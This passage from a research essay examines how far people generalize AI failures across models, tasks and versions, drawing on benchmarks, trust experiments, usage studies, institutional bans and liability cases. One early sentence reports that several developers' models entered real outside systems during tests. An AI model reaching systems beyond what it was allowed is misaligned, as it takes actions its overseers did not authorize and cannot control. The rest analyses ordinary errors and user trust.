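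A strong model's failure should also lower expectations of a weak model more than a weak model's failure should lower expectations of a strong one. Suppose the strong model fails 10 percent of questions and the weak one fails 40 percent, including all those that the strong one fails. If the strong model gets a question wrong, the weak one does too. Expected success on that question falls by 60 points for the weak model and 90 for the strong one, a transfer ratio of 0.67. If the weak model gets a question wrong, the strong one has a 75 percent chance of being right. Expected success then falls by 15 points for the strong model and 60 for the weak one, a ratio of 0.25. An older model miscounted the letters in "seventeen", so the error was weaker evidence against OpenAI's newest model than a miscount by the newest model would have been against the older one.

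Some failures reveal a problem that many developers share. In summer 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, so people who took the first incident as a warning about other companies' models were partly right.

### How far ability carries over between tasks

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, can show whether a model that is bad at one task tends to be bad at others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Its main analysis covered twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a single model at one setting, such as a given length of reasoning. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average of 0.79, so a model that was well below average on one benchmark was usually well below average on the rest.

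A single general score also predicted performance on new kinds of test. For each of four benchmarks based on paid work, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other benchmarks. A simple average of those results accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and a more detailed description of each model's strengths raised this only to 81 percent. Accuracy on some tasks is therefore useful evidence about accuracy on others, and someone who resets their expectations completely with each new task ignores it.

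A transfer ratio of 0.79 would still be too high for most users, because the leaderboard includes models of very different ages. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together. Suppose the general part of ability has a variance of 4 across all models and the task-specific part has a variance of 1. The warranted ratio is then 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. General ability may vary much less among the current leading models. If its variance is 0.5 and the task-specific variance is still 1, the ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. A user who knows that a chatbot runs on one of the best models should therefore infer much less about its other abilities from one failure than a user who doesn't know how good the model is.

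Zhu tried to measure this by removing the effect of release date. The leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The estimate of this drop is imprecise, and the drop could be due to chance, but even at the lower figure a general factor accounts for most of the shared variation.

Other estimates support the same conclusion but are open to similar doubts. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores came from the same leaderboard, so it is not independent confirmation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the share of variation explained by the leading component fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September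 2024 onward, when companies began to train models to reason at length. The drop may mean that abilities have become more specialized, but the later group had only four models.

The estimated size of the general part also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis, which Krakauer used, treats all variation in scores as shared, including variation from measurement error and from abilities that only one benchmark tests. This can make the general part look too large. Factor analysis, which Zhu used for the estimates adjusted for release date, separates shared variation from the rest.

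### Large gaps within a single model

Performance can differ greatly between tasks even when it has a strong general component. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents succeeded on 79 percent of the tasks in which they monitored training runs, but only 25 percent of those in which they wrote code for serving models to users. A researcher who had only seen them write that code, and assumed they were equally good at everything, would have underestimated their success rate at monitoring by 54 percentage points.

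Even a researcher who followed the standard would have greatly underestimated the agents' success on monitoring. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose the researcher starts from 46 percent and then sees 25 percent success on the coding tasks, which is 21 points lower. With a warranted ratio of one-third, the researcher should lower the estimate for monitoring by 7 points, to 39 percent. The true figure was 79 percent. A warranted ratio is right on average over many pairs of tasks, but it can be badly wrong for any one pair. A few results on the task itself are much more useful than the right ratio.

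OpenAI's figures describe the tasks its researchers chose to delegate. If they delegate only the easiest monitoring jobs but try agents on the hardest coding, the gap between the two will look larger than it would on tasks of equal difficulty.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that a model's performance can differ even between closely related tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, the same model produced a cluttered one with too much information. That failure was not a good reason to stop using the model for charts.

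### Models with equal scores and unequal work

Models from different companies can also have similar overall scores but perform differently on particular tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two leaders were roughly tied on the index, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the work tasks. A user disappointed by GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks would have over-generalized if they had assumed from the similar index scores that Claude Fable 5.2 would do no better.

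GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Epoch's test doesn't mean that it is worse at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite a poor rating in software engineering. The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so a few tasks that suit one company's model could produce a sizable gap.

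The models' predecessors already differed in similar ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. As in the example of the five kinds of task, someone who knows the overall scores has a reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to do better on other tasks because its programming is weaker.

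Yet both Epoch rounds also support generalizing widely from a failure. In November, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In October, the models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. A user who watched one leading model fail to plan a research project would have been right to doubt that any other leading model could do it unsupervised, even though some came closer than others.

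### How much changes between versions

A model's closest relative is its next version, since the same company builds it to do the same jobs better. One typical improvement is on a test of computer use, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But averages don't show whether the new version fails at the same tasks as the old one.

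*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a question a "negative flip" if the old version answered it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. Negative flips occur even when the average improves. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted them when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5, the new model got wrong 4.8 percent of the judgments the old one had made correctly with one set of instructions, and 11.5 percent with another. A user could therefore see a new version as a safe replacement or a risky one depending on how they phrase their requests.

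These rates allow a rough estimate of how far a failure should carry over to the next version. Suppose GPT-6 Astra failed 4.8 percent of the computer tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could do. To reach its overall score, Astra would have to fail about 71 percent of the tasks that Sol failed. The warranted transfer ratio on the same task is the difference between these two failure rates, 71 minus 5 percent, or about 0.66. If Astra instead failed 11.5 percent of the tasks Sol could do, it would fail 58 percent of the tasks Sol failed, and the ratio would be 0.46. The flip rates come from a different task and another company's models, so these figures only illustrate the method. They suggest that an old version's failure can remain a useful warning about the same task, though a user should try the new version before ruling it out.

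Successes also need rechecking when a new model replaces an old one. In the same study of relevance judgments, Llama 3.1 got 6.7 percent of Llama 3's correct judgments wrong, although it made about 19 percent more correct judgments overall. A person who relied on Llama 3 for those cases would have gotten worse results from Llama 3.1.

How much a new model version changes can also differ greatly between companies. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent again and Fable 5.2 averaged 82. The two rounds may not be directly comparable, because Epoch can change its tasks as models improve and had already dropped the basic chart task by October. If they are comparable, a user who expected the November models to score the same as the October ones would have been right about OpenAI's model but 17 points too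 low for Anthropic's.

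## Whether distrust after a failure changes use, and for how long

Most of the evidence that people generalize AI failures widely comes from ratings participants gave minutes after reading a story. Some participants also said how likely they would be to apply for benefits, but nobody checked what they did later. Distrust matters more if it lasts and changes whether people use AI or how carefully they check its output. Few studies follow users for more than an hour after an error, and those that do rarely cover more than one AI system.

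### What users remember about hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe asked 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust. Participants answered online between December 2024 and January 2025, mostly in their own words, with ChatGPT as the main example. Among those who used language models, 49 percent said their trust had not changed, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a large one.

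Only 68 percent of these people were sure they had come across a hallucination, so the 49 percent figure may make hallucinations look less damaging than they are. If everyone else reported unchanged trust, the 51 percent who lost trust would make up three quarters of those who were sure they had seen one. The true share is probably lower, because some participants apparently lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

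Few people described using AI less. Two participants said they had cut back, others had returned to search engines for facts, and one had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Checking was more common, with 38 percent saying they always checked the answers, 51 percent sometimes and 11 percent never.

Many participants decided how far to trust an answer by how much it mattered. About 11 percent described adjusting their trust this way, and 25 percent said the possible consequences determined whether they checked an answer. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would do no harm, but only 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be right. They may have expected the same accuracy on every task but required more certainty when more was at stake.

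These answers are weak evidence of how trust changed, because Ryser and colleagues asked only once and participants had to remember how much they used to trust ChatGPT. Someone who now checks everything may wrongly remember having always been wary. Some participants also contradicted themselves, saying they checked every answer but admitting that they relied on AI summaries without checking them. People who had given up on AI after a bad experience were also less likely to take part in a survey about using it. And because the questions used ChatGPT to stand for language models in general, we can't tell whether people lost trust in ChatGPT alone or in its competitors too.

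### Minutes after an error

Experiments that record people's choices don't rely on their memory. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. They instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer in the first four conversations and others to argue for the wrong one. They measured how often people adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth.

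When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. People started out trusting the assistants and became more cautious only when they had evidence of mistakes.

Experiments based on news stories about failed algorithms probably overstate how much distrust an average error causes in everyday use, because participants learn of the failure from the story, while a chatbot user may never find out that an answer was wrong.

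Even when people do learn about errors, they may not rely on the system less overall. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made their own predictions, then saw an AI's and could revise theirs. The AI was a statistical model, not a chatbot, and was right about 79 percent of the time in tests. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance to the AI's prediction that people moved:

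weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) ÷ (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees the AI predict 80 and settles on 60 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

People who saw what happened to each couple relied on the AI more, on average, than people who did not. But after following advice that made their prediction worse, they relied on the AI less for the next couple. They also moved away from the AI's prediction instead of towards it in 6.6 percent of predictions, compared with 3.2 percent for people who did not see the outcomes. So an error can reduce reliance for a while even as a good overall record increases it. Ahn and colleagues looked only one prediction ahead, so their results don't show how long the drop lasted.

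A laboratory study, *When Robots Say No* (2025), followed the recovery for longer. Participants repeatedly rated their trust in a robot, which did something partway through to break that trust. Ratings fell and then rose again. By the end they averaged 7.89 among people who had heard an explanation from the robot, close to the earlier level, and 6.21 among those who had not. Each group had only 19 people, and the ratings came from a single experiment with one robot. By contrast, bets in the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues did not appear to recover after the AI made five confident mistakes. That AI gave no explanation, which may be one reason, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

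### Weeks and months after an error

Researchers need records of everyday use to see whether errors affect use after an experiment ends. In the field experiment with the parenting chatbot, the kind of mistake people had seen still affected use over the next three weeks, though very few people used the chatbot at all.

For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected data over a longer period. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students at an American university, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted the messages into categories and tested whether what happened in one week predicted how much a student used ChatGPT in the next. The figures below show how many more or fewer interactions followed a week in which an event was one standard deviation more common.

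| Event in one week | Change in interactions the next week |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologized for an error | +31 |
| ChatGPT gave a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9 |
| The student expressed frustration | −12 |
| ChatGPT said it could not do something | −12 |
| The student had to reword a request | −13 |

Ammari and colleagues conclude that students value having an error acknowledged and fixed, so an apology can more than make up for a mistake. But ChatGPT usually apologizes when a student disputes an answer, and students who do so may be working on long assignments that would bring them back the following week anyway. Apologies also tend to follow wrong answers, so it is hard to separate the effects of apologies from those of errors with only 36 students. One student repeatedly told ChatGPT that its code did not work and received an apology each time, but never a working solution.

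A second analysis found that students who received more wrong answers kept using ChatGPT for longer. This doesn't show that errors keep people from leaving. The researchers treated the last message in each donated history as the point when the student left, even if the student used ChatGPT again the day after donating. The analysis also used 23 predictors for 36 people, which makes chance patterns likely. And students who use a chatbot for longer have more time to see wrong answers.

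The conversations show what people do after a mistake. One student spent 141 turns testing small variations of a line of code to find out when they could trust ChatGPT. Another insulted ChatGPT and ended the conversation when it could not compare two pages of a coloring book.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, found similar variety when 25 students reported on 194 of their own ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The students didn't get what they wanted in 23 percent of the conversations, yet their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. Failed conversations took about twice as many messages as successful ones. One frustrated student generalized narrowly, going back to simple tasks that ChatGPT was known to do well. Another gave up on a coding problem and switched to a different programming language, apparently still using ChatGPT. The students chose which conversations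 to report, so the failure rate may not be typical, and two weeks is too short to tell whether anyone eventually stopped using ChatGPT.

Some older evidence suggests that people leave quickly after a failure. *RAW* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how often users drop out of a conversation after a chatbot refuses a request, cites a 2020 finding by Li and others on long-term departures from a chatbot. About 45 percent of those departures followed a single error that stopped a conversation from making progress, and 90 percent followed three or fewer. Chatbots in 2020 could do far less than today's. The figures also leave out how many people met the same errors and stayed, so they don't show whether the errors made people more likely to leave. Dropping out of a conversation is also different from leaving the service, since a user who closes the window may return later.

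### Switching to another model

Many people use several chatbots, and some switch their main one. In a late 2025 survey, 82 percent of 170 active users had used at least two in the previous six months (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main chatbot, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Disappointed users would have little reason to try a competitor if they counted one failure against all AI.

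Invented facts were among the most common complaints, but the survey didn't show that they caused people to switch. ChatGPT had the most users, so most people who switched would be leaving it, whatever their reasons. Awan and colleagues also recruited mainly through technology forums, whose users are more likely than average to try new models. People who had stopped using AI altogether would not have been in the sample.

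In usage records from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, most users of a given model soon stop using it, but some groups of DeepSeek users came back after two or three months (*State of AI*, 2026). The records don't show why people left. They may have switched because another model was cheaper or newer, not because the first one made mistakes.

Software developers seem loyal to the company whose model they use, or find it hard to leave. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications changed after a company withdrew the model they used. Among 2,236 changes that named a new model, only 8 percent moved to a different company, while 16 percent added a second company's model alongside the first. A withdrawn model is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, but it does give developers a reason to rely less on the company. The small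 share of moves suggests that use can be a poor measure of trust when changing suppliers takes work.

Experience may also affect how far distrust spreads. Ammari and colleagues cite research by Rapp and others in which people with a computing background or a lot of practice with language models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices were more likely to see it as something the model had done of its own accord, and some came to fear AI in general. If experience does limit how far distrust spreads, experiments with people who have rarely used a chatbot will find wider generalization than the same experiments with regular users.

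### When an algorithm is the normal choice

People's reactions could also change as AI becomes ordinary. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested whether people judge an algorithm's mistakes less harshly when algorithms are the normal way to do a job. They ran two experiments, with 594 and 605 American online workers, using imaginary algorithms for college admissions and for checking loudspeakers.

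Participants first read that either people or algorithms normally did the job. The normal choice had been used for ten years and by 85 percent of the field, and the organization depended on it. Participants then read that a person or an algorithm had failed a test, missing either 16 of 30 students who later did not graduate or 12 of 30 faulty speakers. They rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6, and chose whether people or algorithms should do the job in future.

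| Experiment and measure | Normal choice | Algorithm failed | Person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: severity | People | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| | Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 |
| Speakers: severity | People | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| | Algorithms | 5.16 | 4.93 |
| Admissions: still recommended | People | 11% | 55% |
| | Algorithms | 19% | 18% |
| Speakers: still recommended | People | 6% | 48% |
| | Algorithms | 31% | 7% |

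When algorithms were the normal choice, the gap between how harshly people judged the algorithm and the human shrank by more than half in both experiments. In the admissions experiment, this was mostly because people became harsher on the human, whose severity rating rose by 0.37 points while the algorithm's fell by 0.10. Recommendations changed much more than ratings. In the speaker experiment, participants went from strongly preferring a person who had failed to preferring an algorithm that had failed.

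Those recommendations may reflect caution about change rather than forgiveness. Participants knew that the organization depended on the normal choice, so even if that choice made mistakes, replacing it could be costly. They may also have assumed that something 85 percent of the field used must work fairly well. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. For the same reasons, someone whose whole office uses a chatbot might keep using it even after a mistake badly damaged their trust.

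More than a billion people now use AI, so findings from 2020 to 2022 may overstate how harshly people would judge an algorithm's mistake today. Longoni and colleagues asked about algorithms that did clerks' work, and some of the extra distrust they found may have arisen because the algorithms were new. Tariq argues in *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (The Conversation, August 2025) that tolerance of errors will grow as people rely on algorithms more. However, the experiments compared two descriptions of a job at one time and did not measure how people's reactions changed over the years.

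What counts as normal also depends on the task. Someone who drafts every email with a chatbot may still expect a caseworker to decide benefit claims. So the old results may still hold for benefit decisions, even if people have become more forgiving of mistakes in translation or web search.

Greater tolerance also wouldn't necessarily change how far distrust spreads from one algorithm to another. If a mistake now reduces trust in both the failed algorithm and a similar one by half as much as before, the transfer ratio stays the same. Repeating the experiments of Longoni and colleagues with today's chatbot users, and adding groups that read about no failure, would show whether the ratio has changed too.

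### Negative opinions and growing use

Opinion polls show little sign that familiarity has made Americans like AI more. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

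Yet use has grown quickly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use was increasing while opinions got worse.

If 62 percent of adults use AI at least occasionally and 64 percent think it is developing too fast, at least 26 percent must do both. The figures come from different polls almost a year apart, but that minimum would be higher if use has continued to grow.

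Part of the explanation is that people judge different things when they answer a poll and when they use AI. A person can worry about the pace of AI development and still expect ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Neither concern depends on how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, and someone might even fear for their job because AI does it well.

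People also use AI for tasks where an error does little harm. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that search and work were the most common uses of chatbots, while only one in ten adults used them for emotional support. An error in a search may waste a minute, and errors at work often have minor consequences if the user can spot them.

An employee who has to use the AI system their company bought may distrust it and still use it every day. Even in the smart-home study, where people were free to choose, trust in the faulty room fell a lot but use fell much less.

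The polls aren't evidence that failures have made people distrust AI in general, because the results don't show whether respondents had experienced a failure or what they thought before it. Rising use isn't evidence against such distrust either, because use might have risen faster if AI had made fewer mistakes. Some of the 38 percent who never used AI may have avoided it because they had heard about failures.

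### Measuring lasting distrust

Most users carry on after an error, and many try a competitor's model, which could suggest that wide generalization matters little. But it may still matter if distrust leads people to check more rather than use AI less, since checking everything can use up much of the time AI saves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) supports a link between trust and accepting wrong answers. When a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right one. But that result compares people with different levels of trust, so it doesn't show that a failure makes anyone check more.

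The total use of each chatbot can't settle the disagreement, because people who leave one may take their work to another that they also trust less than before. Suppose someone gives ten tasks a week to ChatGPT and five to Claude. After ChatGPT makes a bad mistake, they move three of its tasks to Claude and start doing one of its tasks and one of Claude's original five by hand. ChatGPT has lost 40 percent of its original tasks and Claude has lost 20 percent, a transfer ratio of 0.5. But ChatGPT's total falls from ten to six while Claude's rises from five to seven, so the totals alone suggest that the failure only helped Claude.

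The most useful measure would be whether people keep giving a second AI the same tasks after a first AI fails, and how often they check its answers. Volunteers could let researchers record their use of several chatbots for a few months. The researchers would tell some volunteers, chosen at random, about a real error in an answer they had received, and wait until the end to tell the others about errors in theirs. They could then measure how long the two groups took to behave alike again. Ojewale and colleagues' browser extension already links ChatGPT conversations to users' own verdicts, and other researchers can adapt it to different chatbots.

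## What generalizing too widely or too narrowly costs

People who draw the wrong lesson from an AI failure may give up help that would have been good, or go on to accept help that turns out to be bad. There are four main errors:

- avoiding a good system because a different one failed
- avoiding a good use of a system because another use failed
- trusting a system with a new use because an old one went well
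- treating a fault that many companies' models share as one company's problem

Organizations can make the same errors as individual users, and their decisions affect everyone who works for them.

### One court report and fifteen blocked tools

In 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help write a report for a children's court. The report cited a child's doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys, although the doll was part of the abuse allegations against the father. The mistake did not change the court's decision. The worker had also sent the family's personal details to OpenAI.

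According to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff from November 2024 to November 2026. The list included ChatGPT, but also Claude, Gemini and the writing aid Grammarly. The department also had to block Microsoft 365 Copilot and keep looking for similar new tools to block.

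Whether the regulator generalized too far depends on whether it was responding to the privacy failure or the accuracy failure. Any web-based tool that sends text to an outside company could expose a family's details, however accurate its answers are, so a transfer ratio near 1 is reasonable for that risk. ChatGPT's misreading of the evidence in 2023 is a much poorer guide to whether Grammarly can correct a spelling mistake, or how well a 2026 model would read the same file. The order also covered all official duties, so a worker could not use Claude to shorten a notice about office parking. But it applied only to child protection staff, and other employees of the department could still use the tools.

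The regulator's general advice also depends on the type of risk rather than on who made the tool. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) recommends that all public organizations in the state limit the information they enter into such tools.

In Britain, West Midlands Police stopped using AI after Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, invented a football match. The force had cited the match in a report that helped justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in Birmingham in November 2025. According to Gizmodo, Maccabi had never played the supposed opponent, West Ham, which played a Greek team on the day of the supposed match. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, then admitted that it had.

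The chief constable retired in January 2026. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that the acting successor, Scott Green, turned Copilot off and said the force would not use AI again until it had guidelines. If officers had also been using Copilot to summarize meetings, they lost that use too, although the invented match was little reason to doubt the summaries. If the force had turned down a better tool from another company, it would have made the other error of avoidance.

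A ban on AI also can't fix the human part of the failure. Inspectors found confirmation bias in the force's decision, and someone could have caught the false match by checking West Ham's fixtures. An officer looking for evidence to support a decision already made could find an equally false claim on a website. In August 2026, the police watchdog IOPC (2026) announced an investigation into the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

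As these cases show, organizations sometimes restrict many tools, or all AI, after one incident. We can't tell from the cases how common this is, because organizations that carry on as before rarely make the news.

### Three chatbots checking a fourth

California lawyer Amir Mostafavi made the opposite kind of mistake. According to the California Court of Appeal in *Noland v. Land* (2025), he drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In his opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from past cases were false, and the court fined him $10,000. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025), Mixon, the court's managing attorney, identifies the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok and concludes that "AI cannot verify AI".

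Mostafavi told the court he had not known that AI invents legal sources, so he was not reacting to an earlier failure by ChatGPT. But his check could work only if other companies' models caught ChatGPT's mistakes. A law firm that replaced ChatGPT with a competitor's chatbot to avoid invented quotations would make the same assumption. The case is weaker evidence that the four models shared a fault, because it is unclear exactly what he asked the checking models to do and whether they could look up the cited cases. Mixon's conclusion is also too broad, since a tool that compares each quotation with the original judgment could catch many false quotations.

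The case also illustrates how people come to trust AI with a new task because it did well on an earlier one. A lawyer who sees a chatbot improve a paragraph may assume that it can quote a judgment. A doctor who has had good results with AI-written appointment letters might trust the same assistant to work out a child's dose. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and others in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it, although earlier successes may not have caused the misjudgment.

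The court generalized widely across systems and narrowly across tasks. It published its opinion as a warning that lawyers must read every source they cite, whether they got it from ChatGPT, another AI tool or somewhere else. It also said there was "nothing inherently wrong" with lawyers using AI appropriately. Its rule prevents the harm and still lets lawyers use ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph.

### Counting the cost

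Suppose a firm has 10 easy and 10 hard tasks. As in Dreyfuss and Raux's adoption experiment, people succeed on 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 66 percent of both.

| Who does the work | Easy tasks done well | Hard tasks done well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy tasks, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
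| People do everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

A manager who sees the AI fail at easy tasks and stops using it for hard ones too loses 4.3 successes, compared with only 1.2 for a manager who sees it do well at hard tasks and hands over the easy ones as well. The firm would also lose 4.3 successes if this AI had never failed and the manager rejected it because another company's product had.

These totals treat all mistakes as equally harmful, but an AI's mistake on a hard task may do extra damage, for example because nobody at the firm can recognize it. The table measures this extra harm in successes, so a value of 2 means that one such mistake cancels out two tasks done well. The AI fails 3.4 of the 10 hard tasks on average, so when it does the hard tasks, each unit of extra harm per mistake lowers the total by 3.4.

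| Extra harm per AI mistake on a hard task | People easy, AI hard | AI does everything | People do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 10.1 |

Using AI for everything becomes worse than not using it once the extra harm exceeds about 0.9 successes (3.1 ÷ 3.4). Dividing the work becomes worse than not using AI once the extra harm exceeds about 1.3 successes (4.3 ÷ 3.4). Above 1.3, a manager who gave up on AI for the wrong reason would still have made the best choice.

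The ranking changes differently if the extra harm comes from AI mistakes on easy tasks, perhaps because nobody checks them. Dividing the work then stays best no matter how harmful those mistakes are, because people do all the easy tasks. Using AI for everything still becomes worse than using people for everything at about 0.9.

Both calculations assume that people's mistakes do no extra harm. If a person's mistake on a hard task is as damaging as the AI's, the case for giving those tasks to AI gets stronger, since people fail 7.7 of them.

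The cost of treating a shared fault as one company's problem is that a second model provides less protection than people expect. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of quotations wrong, and a competitor's chatbot would get 10 percent wrong too. The lawyer uses the second as a checker, and it misses a false quotation only when it would have made a mistake there itself. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of quotations are false and pass the check. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found for leading models on a different task, the figure is about 4.8 percent:

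0.10 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.048

The second model still catches about half of the false quotations. But a lawyer who expects one false quotation in 100, when there are about five, may file the brief without reading the cases.

### When rivals share the blame

How widely users generalize also affects how much developers spend on preventing failures. Suppose a failure would cost the AI industry $10 million in lost business, and the company responsible could prevent it for $6 million. If users blame only that company, it would lose the full $10 million, so preventing the failure leaves it $4 million better off. If users can't tell five equally large companies apart, each would lose $2 million. The responsible company is then $4 million better off doing nothing, although the industry would gain from prevention.

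If the industry's total loss stays the same and each company loses business in proportion to lost trust, the responsible company's share depends on the transfer ratio to each of its four rivals:

share of the loss = 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × transfer ratio)

Spending $6 million on prevention saves the company money only if it would otherwise bear more than 60 percent of the $10 million loss, which requires the ratio to be below about 0.17. At a ratio of 0.25, the company would bear half the loss, or $5 million, so it would not spend the $6 million.

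However, wide distrust might increase the total loss instead of dividing the same loss among companies. If the responsible company still loses $10 million and its rivals lose business as well, it has as much reason to prevent the failure as before. It would still spend less on prevention than is best for the industry as a whole, because it ignores its rivals' losses.

*Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) models the same problem among farm producers who share a regional reputation, with Washington apples as the example. When buyers can't trace a product to its producer, each producer chooses a lower quality than would be best for the group. The problem should be smaller for AI companies because they put their own names on their products, but it is more serious when a business builds a chatbot on an AI model and doesn't say which one.

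A shared reputation can weaken or strengthen incentives. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, modeled two firms that sell under either one brand or two. In their model, a shared brand tempts each firm to rely on the other's investment in the long run, but in the short run it reduces the temptation to cut quality while relying on a good reputation. In a 2016 draft, Neeman and colleagues found that a shared brand can strengthen incentives when its reputation starts low and the main concern is quality control. Polls suggest that AI has a poor reputation, but competing AI companies don't sell under one brand, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to them.

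Users can also blame the wrong company in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about a canceled booking. Customers blame the agency, not the model's developer. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one developer serves several competing firms, and only the firms lose money when the AI makes a mistake. The developer can add safety training that helps all of them, and it recovers some of the cost through the fees it negotiates. But it doesn't receive the full benefit, so it may invest too little in safety.

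Competition has the opposite effect on the firms that use the model, which generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit because each wants to do better than its rivals. The theory covers ordinary mistakes that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, and Tsoy did not test it against real companies' spending.

### Standards and shared incident reports

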